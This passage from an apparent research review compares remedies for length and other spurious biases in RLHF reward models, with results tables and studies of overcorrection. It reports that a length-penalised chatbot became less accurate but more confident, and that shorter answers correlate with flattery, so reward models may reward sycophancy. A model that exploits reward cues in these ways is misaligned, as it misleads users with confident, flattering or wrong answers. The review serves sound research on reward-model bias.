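| Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| Mismatched answers added | 52.5 | 43.3 | 8.31 | 1,723 |

The data remedy did better on both win rates, while ODIN gave shorter answers and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Both methods did far better than the ordinary model on the adjusted win rate and MT-Bench. The comparison slightly favours the data remedy because that remedy more than tripled the number of training examples, and the paper does not test whether the extra data helped for other reasons.

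On a standard test of reward models, the method raised average accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent and accuracy on difficult chat questions from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that accidental cues affect mathematics and coding answers less, which would leave the method less to fix.

Two later papers change how the reward model is trained. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty to the training and reports better results than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports higher length-adjusted win rates than its baselines. These results don't show how either method compares with adding mismatched answers.

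### Generated pairs and overcorrection

Newer methods of correcting the data use language models to write relevant answers that differ in chosen ways, which mismatched answers do not provide. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate some pairs of answers that differ in a real quality, such as factual accuracy, and others that differ mainly in accidental features and are treated as ties. A language model lists the real qualities, so nobody has to list the accidental features.

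*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from a known bias. GPT-4o rewrites a rejected answer to show the bias, and a judge keeps the pair only if the preferred answer is still better and free of the bias. This produced between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models, far fewer than the 1.7 million examples that Liu and colleagues added. When the cue appears only in rejected answers, a model could learn to penalise the cue itself.

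Attempts to remove length bias from reward models may have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model preferred long answers, while newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, sometimes scored short wrong answers above correct ones. A developer who checks only whether a model still favours long answers would miss a bias towards short ones.

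Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with and without a penalty for each token, using four runs per setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (%) | 56 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 80 | 84 |

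The chatbot became less accurate and more confident, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models tend to treat hedging as a lack of confidence, so a chatbot penalized for long answers drops its qualifications first. Part of the loss in accuracy could simply be due to shorter answers having less room for useful content. In either case, someone measuring only length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

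This experiment changed the reward rather than the data, but balanced data can fail in the same way if other cues remain. Lamparth and colleagues also studied 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and found that flattering responses, which took the person's side, were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward model that ends up scoring short answers higher might therefore score flattering ones higher too, although the chatbot trained with the penalty did not become measurably more flattering.

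Measuring length bias across all prompts together can also hide a failure. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts a trained reward model's scores without changing its data or weights. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before. The comparison within a prompt matters more because reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt.

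Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a remedy has done this, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. A chatbot trained with the reward model will write answers that are not in the set, and the outcome depends on which chatbot the training starts from. They recommend using each treated reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to choose among each chatbot's answers, and then checking the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery.
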